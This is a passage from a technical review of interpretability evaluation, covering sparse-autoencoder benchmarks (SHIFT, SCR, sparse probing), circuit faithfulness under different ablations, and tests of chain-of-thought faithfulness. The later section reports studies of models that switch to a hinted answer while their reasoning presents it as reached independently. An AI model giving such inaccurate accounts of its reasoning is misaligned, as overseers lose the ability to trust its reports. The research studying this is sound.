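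SHIFT itself also appears to depend heavily on individual words. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that ablating latents only at the embedding, where the model has not yet used any context, raised accuracy from 59% to 86%. This was nearly as much as ablating latents throughout the model, which raised it to 88%. A latent at the embedding can detect the word "she", but it can't detect that a passage is about a woman if no single word indicates this.

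Ablating only latents from later layers gave an average accuracy of 84% in both Karvonen and colleagues' experiment and a separate replication. The replication also measured accuracy for whichever combination of profession and gender the classifier handled worst. This was 76% with all 55 latents ablated, 72.3% with only the ten embedding latents ablated, and 58.5% with only the 45 later-layer latents ablated. The two sets of latents look almost equally useful to ablate when judged by average accuracy, but ablating the embedding latents gave much higher worst-group accuracy.

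Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, agrees that word deletion matches it on this task. Marks distinguishes between a method working as intended and beating simpler alternatives. SHIFT would have failed if ablation had left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the bias, and the experiment showed that it did not. But the word-deletion result shows that SHIFT did not beat simpler alternatives on this dataset.

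Marks also accepts a more serious possibility, that SHIFT works here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks considers the results without embedding latents very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and wants tests on other tasks. One advantage of SHIFT over word deletion is that a person doesn't need to know the unwanted cue beforehand and may discover it by reading the latents.

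That advantage doesn't carry over to SCR, which uses gender labels to choose latents. A high SCR score on Bias in Bios may mean only that an SAE has latents for a few gendered words. This weakens SCR as a measure of disentanglement, but it probably doesn't explain why the variational SAE scored better on SCR in Baker and Li's comparison. That SAE also scored better on at least three of the four pairs of Amazon product categories, where the unwanted cue is the review's sentiment. Some words signal sentiment too, but they are harder to list than pronouns.

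### Five datasets or 113

SAEBench now has two versions of sparse probing. Gupte and colleagues still used the original one, with five datasets, in November 2026. The other, sae-probes, is based on Kantamneni and colleagues' collection of 113 datasets, which includes tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, New York boroughs and logical entailment. The original designs differ in more than size:

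| | Five datasets | 113 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35 | 113 |
| Longest text | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Probe input | Latents averaged over the text | Latents on the last token |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a penalty tuned by cross-validation |
| Main score | Accuracy | AUC |

Chanin ran both versions on four public SAEs and reported accuracy for both, averaged over five runs:

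| SAE | Five datasets, 1 latent | 113 datasets, 1 latent | Five datasets, 5 latents | 113 datasets, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.763 | 0.871 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, about 65,000 latents | 0.722 | 0.763 | 0.852 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.869 | 0.785 |
| GPT-2 Small, about 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.822 | 0.724 |

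When the probes use one latent, the smaller Gemma SAE scores 0.034 higher than the larger one on the five-dataset version, well above the noise threshold of about 0.013 for averages of five runs. The two SAEs tie on the 113-dataset version. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that dictionary size made little difference to their probes.

With either one or five latents, the Llama SAE scores higher than the larger Gemma SAE on the five-dataset version and lower on the 113-dataset version, by margins far larger than the noise. The SAEs come from different language models, so their scores also depend on how well each model represents the concepts, but changing the benchmark still reverses their order.

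The 113-dataset version is also less noisy, but the number of tasks may not be the only reason. With one latent, the standard deviation between runs was 0.009 on five datasets and 0.001 on 113. If each task added independent noise, going from 35 tasks to 113 would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of only √(113/35), or about 1.8. Chanin credits the tuned penalty as well as the extra datasets. Running the 113 datasets with the original probe would show how much each contributes.

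Using more datasets doesn't guarantee that they are better. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's, and a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. A probe on the last token could use this difference without detecting anything else about AI writing.

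The language of the test can matter just as much. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The French result shows that the latent represents an English phrase, although the English score alone would suggest that it represents living rooms.

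### Probe capacity

A probe's capacity is how complicated a rule it can learn. A linear probe adds up weighted inputs, while a neural network can combine inputs in more complicated ways and memorise exceptions. Using more inputs or a weaker penalty on the weights also raises capacity. A probe with high capacity may succeed because it learned the task itself rather than because the activations represent the concept clearly.

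John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising the labels. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a linear probe with accuracies of 0.92 on the real task and 0.65 on the control task has a selectivity of 0.27. A neural network probe with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.91 has a selectivity of only 0.03, so its slightly better accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the activations.

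Sparse probes use only k latents, but choosing those latents from a large dictionary adds capacity. The earlier comparison to an SAE with random weights works somewhat like a control task, because it shows how well such a probe can do with untrained latents.

Low capacity doesn't ensure that a probe has learned the right concept. Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that a probe often uses features correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the features the probe uses can then delete the wrong information.

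Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the first number in an activation represents profession and the second represents gender. If most nurses in the training data are women, a gender probe might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A common removal method subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction. For a male nurse with activation (3, 0), this part is

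1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44)

which leaves (1.92, −1.44). The nurse signal has fallen by 36%, and the activation now has a gender signal that it didn't have before.

SCR is less vulnerable to this because it ablates latents, so a mixed probe can only change which latents it selects. That change can still do damage. For example, in the three-latent SAE from earlier, the new gender probe would move the nurse latent from third place to second, so SCR would remove it at N = 2.

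Mueller and colleagues checked for both problems. Their explicitness score falls if a probe needs more capacity to predict a concept well, and it was high for every SAE design. Each of their supervised probes recognised its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others. Excess probe capacity and confusion between concepts are therefore unlikely to explain the low steering selectivity in their study.

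### How many latents a probe can use

Changing k, the number of latents the probe uses, can reverse a ranking of SAEs. Suppose a probe on SAE A has an accuracy of 0.80 with the best single latent and 0.85 with 16 latents, while a probe on SAE B goes from 0.70 to 0.90. A ranks higher at k = 1 because it concentrates more of the concept in one latent, but B ranks higher at k = 16 because its latents together contain more information about the concept.

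Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE designs stopped improving at around ten latents, but ReLU SAEs were still improving at 10 to 50. This seems to conflict with SAEBench, where some wide ReLU SAEs did best of all with a single latent. However, about half of the latents in Mueller and colleagues' ReLU SAEs fired at a time, compared with fewer than 3% in their TopK SAEs, so their result may depend more on sparsity than on SAE design.

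The right k depends on the claim. In the earlier tests on artificial data, one latent tracked the true directions better than 16 did for single features, but worse for combinations of features. A claim that single latents match concepts needs a small k, while a larger k better suits concepts that may consist of several features.

### Batch size and the biased probe

Batch size, the number of texts a probe processes before each update of its weights, seems like a minor technical detail. Chanin varied it for SCR with ten latents ablated on artificial data, and computed how well SCR's ranking of 39 SAEs matched the two truth measures:

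| Batch size | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

SCR is a noticeably worse guide to the true features at a batch size of 64 than at 16, SAEBench's default. But these results come from a single random set of nine SCR tasks. At a batch size of 16, the average correlation with GT-MCC over three sets of tasks was 0.64, so the other two sets averaged about 0.57. Changing the tasks can therefore lower the correlation almost as much as raising the batch size from 16 to 64. Every row of the table used the same tasks and SAEs, so differences in these can't explain the drop, but its size could differ on other tasks.

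The biased probe is a likely explanation, because training details partly determine whether it learns profession or gender. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B produced a probe with less than 55% accuracy on gender, so it had almost no gender bias to remove. A smaller batch size gave a more even mixture of profession and gender, and a high learning rate made the mixture less predictable.

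Larger batches also mean fewer updates. With 4,000 texts and five passes through them, a batch size of 16 gives 1,250 updates and a batch size of 64 gives only about 310. With fewer updates, a probe may learn the easier cue, and training may end before it learns much about the harder one. Training for the same number of updates at each batch size would test this.

### Whether data or probes explain the conflict between SCR and TPP

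Switching between five and 113 datasets has reversed a ranking of SAEs, and so has changing k. Changing the batch size has affected how well SCR tracks the ground truth on one set of artificial tasks. Strong correlation between concepts has lowered scores, but it did not cause the disagreement that Mueller and colleagues found. Class imbalance and probe capacity are plausible but unconfirmed causes of reversed SAE rankings.

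No diagnostic has so far shown that dataset imbalance or probe capacity causes the conflict between SCR and TPP, and Baker and Li's five checks tested neither. Imbalance is an unlikely cause because SCR's test set is balanced. The way the probes are trained is a more likely one, since SCR depends on which of two coinciding cues its probe learns, while TPP's probes have no such ambiguity built in.

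One test that takes little compute is to rescore Baker and Li's two SAEs at several batch sizes. If the variational SAE lost its lead on SCR at some sizes, the conflict would depend partly on this training setting. If it kept its lead at every size, batch size would no longer be a plausible explanation.

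## Circuit faithfulness under different ablations

SCR and TPP always remove latents by setting them to zero. Circuit researchers also use ablation, but they replace the removed activations in several different ways, and the choice can change how faithful a circuit appears.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components claimed to carry out a given behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word separately. Each component passes its output to later ones along connections called edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and a useful circuit contains only a small share of them.

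To test whether a circuit is faithful, a researcher keeps it, ablates the rest of the model and measures how much of the behaviour survives. (The faithfulness of the reasoning that a model writes out is a separate question with its own tests.)

### One circuit, two scores

The best-known example is indirect object identification. A prompt mentions that Mary and John visited a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually measure this with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put such measures on a common scale:

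faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

A circuit that fully reproduces the model's preference for "Mary" scores 1, and one that does no better than a completely ablated model scores 0. Here are invented logit differences for one circuit under two ablations:

| Ablation | Circuit | Fully ablated | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 / 3.4 = 0.82 |
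| Resampling | 2.1 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 / 4.2 = 0.64 |

Mean ablation replaces each ablated component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, while resampling uses the component's activation on one other prompt. If the right answer to that prompt is "John", the ablated components push the model towards "John", which is why the fully ablated value is negative.

The fully ablated value affects the score even when the circuit's output stays the same. If the circuit had still reached 3.0 under resampling, its faithfulness would have been 3.6 / 4.2, or 0.86, which is higher than under mean ablation.

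Papers also use different formulas for faithfulness. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described GPT-2's circuit for this task in 2023, divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives 0.83 and 0.58 here. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead defines faithfulness as a distance from the full model (for example, 0.6 and 1.5 here), so lower is better.

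### What each ablation removes

Suppose a head outputs 6 when "Mary" is the right answer and 4 when "John" is. On a "Mary" prompt, zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resampling from a "John" prompt replaces it with 4. Zero ablation removes both the information about which name is right and whatever the two kinds of prompt have in common, such as the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation and resampling both keep this shared part, but mean ablation only removes the information about which name is right, while resampling replaces it with evidence for the wrong name.

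*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example of this last difference. A model has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling from an athlete in a different sport reduces it to 0%, because the model gets information about the wrong sport.

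### The 2024 test of GPT-2's best-known circuit

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the circuit for indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole components (nodes) at specific word positions. Changing one choice at a time moved the score:

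| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher, with a median well over 100% at specific positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though significantly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change matters because the denominator, the full model's logit difference, is very small on some prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Barez and colleagues note the same weakness in recovery scores generally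 and point to a recent alternative that always lies between 0 and 1.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so the correct algorithm is known. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling that edge from another string therefore changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out, but zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit must then include the edge.

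Earlier researchers had judged three resampling-based search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When judged against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. Either circuit can be the correct reference, depending on whether tracking position counts as part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation suits someone who wants a circuit to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits someone interested only in the choice between names.

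This argument explains some of the sensitivity in the table better than the rest. Switching from zero to mean ablation changes what the circuit has to do. But using more reference prompts mostly gives a better estimate of the same average, and the order of averaging changes only how the score is calculated. So a researcher can't defend a score's dependence on either of those choices by saying the task is different.

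### Two kinds of faithfulness in one benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to make such tests comparable. It covers four tasks and gives every prompt a fixed set of counterfactual prompts, such as the same multiple-choice question with the correct answer in a different position. It scores every circuit by resampling from these counterfactual prompts.

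The benchmark also splits faithfulness in two, because researchers had used the word for two different aims. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding components that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the full model, including components that make it do worse. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

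CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In practice, the benchmark uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Suppose that circuits of nearly every size have a faithfulness of 1.5 because they leave out components that favour the wrong answer. Their CPR is about 1.5, which beats the 1 of a perfect copy of the model. Their CMD is about 0.5, which is worse than a perfect copy's 0.

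The two scores can rank search methods in opposite orders, as they did for multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods below estimate effects from gradients, but NAP-IG selects individual neurons and the other two select edges.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

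However, the CPR and CMD columns describe different circuits. For any one set of circuits, CMD is at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 1.87 would require a CMD of at least 0.87. NAP-IG's CMD is only 0.33 because Mueller and colleagues built a separate set of circuits for each metric. For CPR they took the components with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores. The table shows that a method can be good at one aim and poor at the other, but it doesn't show two metrics disagreeing about the same circuits.

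The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reuse both scores, which are therefore becoming a common standard. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) shares CMD's aim and scores a circuit by how often it makes the same choice as the model, including the model's mistakes. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly, a circuit that answers every prompt correctly agrees with the model on only 90% of them.

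### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and varied the words in the prompts. In their task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to output D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a search algorithm that deletes an edge if resampling it barely changes the output. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

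Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from two runs on the same band. The average overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.37 to 0.76 between bands and 0.39 to 0.80 within a band, depending on the model. The differences between circuits are therefore weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. The circuits also worked on one another's words, and adding edges found for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on its own. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate mechanisms.

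The level of detail at which the circuit was tested had a much larger effect on accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that all five conditions shared, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one shared edge, it was between 0.51 and 0.99. If a head sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes two of those edges, this looser test keeps all 100. For the largest model, accuracy was 0.85 higher on the looser test.

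Miller and colleagues found the opposite for indirect object identification, where ablating edges gave higher scores. The results are compatible if the extra edges can hurt as well as help. Keeping them may restore missing steps in the copying task but bring back components that favour the wrong name in indirect object identification. The measures also differ, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% but a recovered logit difference can.

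Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared ablations. Under resampling, a band's own edges helped slightly more on that band than on others, and they suspect that resampling creates this advantage. The table shows the difference between the two gains in accuracy:

| Model | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | 0.068 | −0.001 |
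| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.001 |

The advantage is statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation. But in the three largest models, it is two to four times as large under mean ablation, and more than twice as large relative to the spread of the results. The lack of significance under mean ablation is therefore weak evidence that the advantage is an artefact. The zero-ablation results are also weak evidence, because zero ablation leaves the three largest models near chance, with almost no accuracy to gain on any band.

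Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment on a grammar task. One model had an advantage of 0.019 that was significant only under resampling, but when they compared the ablations directly, they found no reliable difference.

### Completeness, minimality and overlap

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, while completeness measures whether anything outside the circuit could also produce it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it would make it less faithful.

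Suppose either of two heads can produce the full preference for "Mary" alone, and having both adds nothing:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head only | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both heads | 1 | 0 | No |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. The second contains the whole mechanism, but removing either head would not reduce its faithfulness. No circuit for this model is both complete and minimal in this sense.

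GPT-2 has backup heads for indirect object identification, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well different rankings identify these backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation. A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all three methods and with a fourth that uses random noise. Some of the sensitivity to the choice of ablation may therefore come from testing components one at a time.

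Overlap with a known circuit is a different property from faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from two search methods, EAP and EAP-IG. Both sets overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found through interventions on the model, but EAP-IG's were more faithful on many tasks. One likely reason is that these overlaps count components, and a circuit can contain the right components but lack the edges that connect them. Conversely, circuits for the copying task share fewer than half their edges but work about equally well.

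A circuit can also do well on a necessity test without being very specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. But with one search method, ablating another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for a second method.

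The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did, which is the kind of problem Campbell and Fiske described. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks that the first method selects for almost every task. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions, so the problem doesn't depend on which of the two ablations is used.

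### One standard ablation or a stated one

One response to these disagreements is to agree on a single ablation, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does. This makes scores from different laboratories comparable and prevents researchers from choosing the ablation that gives their circuit the best score. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual prompts because every component then has a value that occurs on some input.

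*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation, arguing that it leads to much more complete circuits than resampling from paired prompts. The paper concedes that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from any input that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

A standard ablation also favours search methods that use it. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, EAP did much better when it searched with counterfactual prompts (a CMD of 0.03) than with means (0.29). Mueller and colleagues expected this, because searching with counterfactual prompts resembles the benchmark's test. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each search ranked the true edges above the others. The search with means did slightly better on this measure, at 0.78 against 0.73. One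 small model is not enough to show which search is better, but the counterfactual search's large lead in GPT-2 may come mostly from matching the test.

The other response is to make the ablation part of the claim. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions when the other edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two of these circuits fell to 0.00, while a third still reached 0.92. The paper therefore limits its claims to the ablation it used. Its circuits also seem to become more sensitive to the choice of ablation as the share of ablated edges grows, so this choice probably matters most for the small circuits that are easiest to understand.

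*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the ablation method. This takes little extra work once someone has found a circuit, because only the scoring needs repeating.

A fixed ablation is better for ranking search methods, as long as readers don't take the ranking to show which method finds the true mechanism. A claim about a particular circuit needs more than one ablation. The circuit in the first example recovers 82% of the preference for "Mary" when the rest of the model is held at its average activations, and 64% when those activations come from a "John" prompt. Both figures are correct, and a reader learns more from the two together than from either alone. Researchers who name their ablation could still have tried several and published the highest score, so they should also choose their ablations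 before they see the results.

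## Faithfulness of written explanations under different tests

Language models can explain their own answers in words, but different tests of whether those explanations are faithful give conflicting results. Tests of circuits, which researchers build to explain a model's internal workings, also conflict, as did tests of input attribution, an older kind of explanation.

### Input attribution

An input-attribution method scores how much each word or pixel of an input contributed to a model's output. Some methods use gradients. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple model to the outputs on altered inputs, and SHAP, from 2017, averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. These methods often highlight different words, so researchers needed a way to decide which method to trust.

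Two common tests use the model's confidence. One removes the highlighted words, and a large fall in confidence counts as faithful. The other keeps only the highlighted words, and a small fall counts as faithful. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "Not bad at all, and often superb" is a positive review. One method highlights "superb" and another highlights "not" (the figures are invented):

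| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Fall | Confidence with it alone | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

"Not" does better than "superb" on the first test but worse on the second. Both tests also give the classifier broken sentences, so some of the fall may come from the odd wording.

In 2020, Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability measures from psychology to faithfulness scores for image classifiers. They found the scores too unreliable to rank attribution methods. Chun Sik Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that faithfulness metrics for text classifiers also gave conflicting rankings.

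### What each test changes

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text a model writes before its answer. Suppose a model has to work out how many £3 pens someone can buy with £12. It writes "12 ÷ 3 = 4" and picks option B. The main tests would treat this reasoning as follows:

| Test | What the researcher changes | Faithful if | Faithfulness means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds "I think the answer is C" to the question | The reasoning acknowledges the hint when the answer moves to C | Disclosing what influenced the answer |
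| Early answering, step removal, filler tokens | Cuts the reasoning short, deletes a step or replaces the text with dots | The answer changes | Depending on the text |
| Adding a mistake | Changes the step to "12 ÷ 3 = 5" and lets the model continue | The answer changes | Depending on the text |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part | The answer stays the same | Depending on meaning, not exact wording |
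| Changed question | Swaps the question and keeps the reasoning | The answer stays the same | Taking no shortcut from question to answer |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget what a step states | The answer changes | Depending on the stated knowledge |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied changes of this kind to the reasoning itself on eight multiple-choice tasks. *CASE* (2026) pairs the changed-question test with one that replaces the reasoning but keeps the question.

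Other tests compare two behaviours of the model. CC-SHAP computes how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the reasoning, then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes a factor that the model cited as decisive in its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

These definitions can conflict even on the pen problem. A capable model can divide 12 by 3 without writing out the steps, so its answer may stay the same when a researcher deletes the reasoning. The reasoning would then fail the dependence tests even if it described exactly what the model computed.

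### Three classifiers on the same reasoning

The hint test requires deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision matters. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young ran three classifiers on the reasoning from each of these cases.

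The first classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as a mention of what the professor suggested, and rated 74.4% of the cases faithful. The second used the same patterns and sent the cases they missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and rated 69.7% faithful. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the rates Young lists for separate kinds of hint average to 81.9%. The other two figures are consistent across Young's results.

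The gap between the panel and Claude ranged from 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points for single models, and it changed their ranking:

| Model | Patterns plus panel | Claude | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1st, then 7th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4th, then 5th |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9th, then 3rd |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12th on both |

Across all 12 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.67. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

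The disagreement was largest for sycophancy hints, which present someone's opinion about the answer. Of 2,034 such cases, the panel version alone rated 883 faithful, and Claude alone rated only 2 faithful. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the sycophancy cases, but their overall rates would produce 53.7% agreement by chance, so κ is only 0.06. For hints about a grader, κ was 0.42. The classifiers disagreed on 19% of those cases, but their overall rates differed by only 2.9 points because the disagreements mostly cancelled out.

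In a typical disagreement, the reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the problem and describes the matching answer as independently reached. The patterns classify this as faithful because the hint appears, while Claude classifies it as unfaithful because the text does not present the hint as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible and thinks they differ because one measures mention of the hint and the other measures dependence on it.

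Claude's reading is better supported if the claim is that reasoning discloses why an answer changed. Every trace in the study comes from a model that switched to the hinted answer, so a report that the model independently agreed with the hint is probably misleading. Mentioning the hint may still be enough for someone who only wants a warning that the prompt contained a suggestion.

Other disputes look more like classification errors. When one model referred to an answer's "expected format", Claude counted this as an implicit reference to a hint in the question's metadata, though the phrase is weak evidence of one. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so part of the gap may come from a difference in setup. Human labels for a sample of the disputed cases would help separate these causes.

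### Two metrics that agree about as often as chance

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored explanations that models wrote after answering. They used two metrics on six datasets and four models. One metric, from a framework called LExT, averages three parts:

- the share of questions generated from the explanation that the model judges it can answer from that explanation;
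- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another option;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once important words are gone.

The other metric uses the smallest edit to the explanation that would make it support a different option. The explanation passes if the model switches to that option when given the edited version in a new session.

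On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the metrics gave opposite results for 48.3% of explanations. The figure ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-70B, and the average over all six datasets was 50.4%.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how many explanations each metric passes, so a rate near 50% is not necessarily pure chance. The published counts limit κ but do not determine it exactly. Across the four models on ECQA, LExT alone passed 417 of 1,240 explanations and the editing metric alone passed 182. κ is highest if LExT passed about 59% overall and the editing metric about 41%, which would make chance agreement 48.2%. Observed agreement was 51.7%, so κ can be at most about 0.07.

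The cut-off for LExT probably contributes to this. Dhaini and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if its score is at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset, so most explanations could fail even if all of them were excellent. The cut-off also does not reliably select the top quarter. For Llama-70B on ECQA, at least 131 of 310 explanations (42%) passed, presumably because many scored exactly at the cut-off.

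Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness. However, the second part of LExT is almost the same test as the editing metric, so the two metrics should agree somewhat for that reason alone. Researchers could compare the editing metric with that part alone, and run both twice, to find out whether the low agreement comes from LExT's other two parts, the cut-off or noise.

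The choice between the metrics can have large practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues put the explanations that scored highest on each metric into prompts as worked examples. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 0.057 lower with explanations chosen by LExT, and 0.405 lower with those chosen by the editing metric, than with randomly chosen ones. Usefulness in a prompt is a different property from faithfulness, so this does not show which metric is right.

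### Training on one metric and scoring with the others

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should usually improve its scores on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework called FaithMATE to check this. FaithMATE samples several pieces of reasoning for each question, scores them on one metric, and trains the model on the best one, either alone or in contrast with the worst. It then scores the trained model on every metric.

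For the tests that corrupt the reasoning, the score is the model's confidence in its answer before the corruption minus its confidence afterwards. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Higher scores are better in the first three columns, and zero is best for paraphrasing.

| Trained on | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
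|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled the added-mistakes score but left the early-answering score unchanged and worsened the paraphrasing score. Training on filler tokens improved the early-answering score more than training on early answering did.

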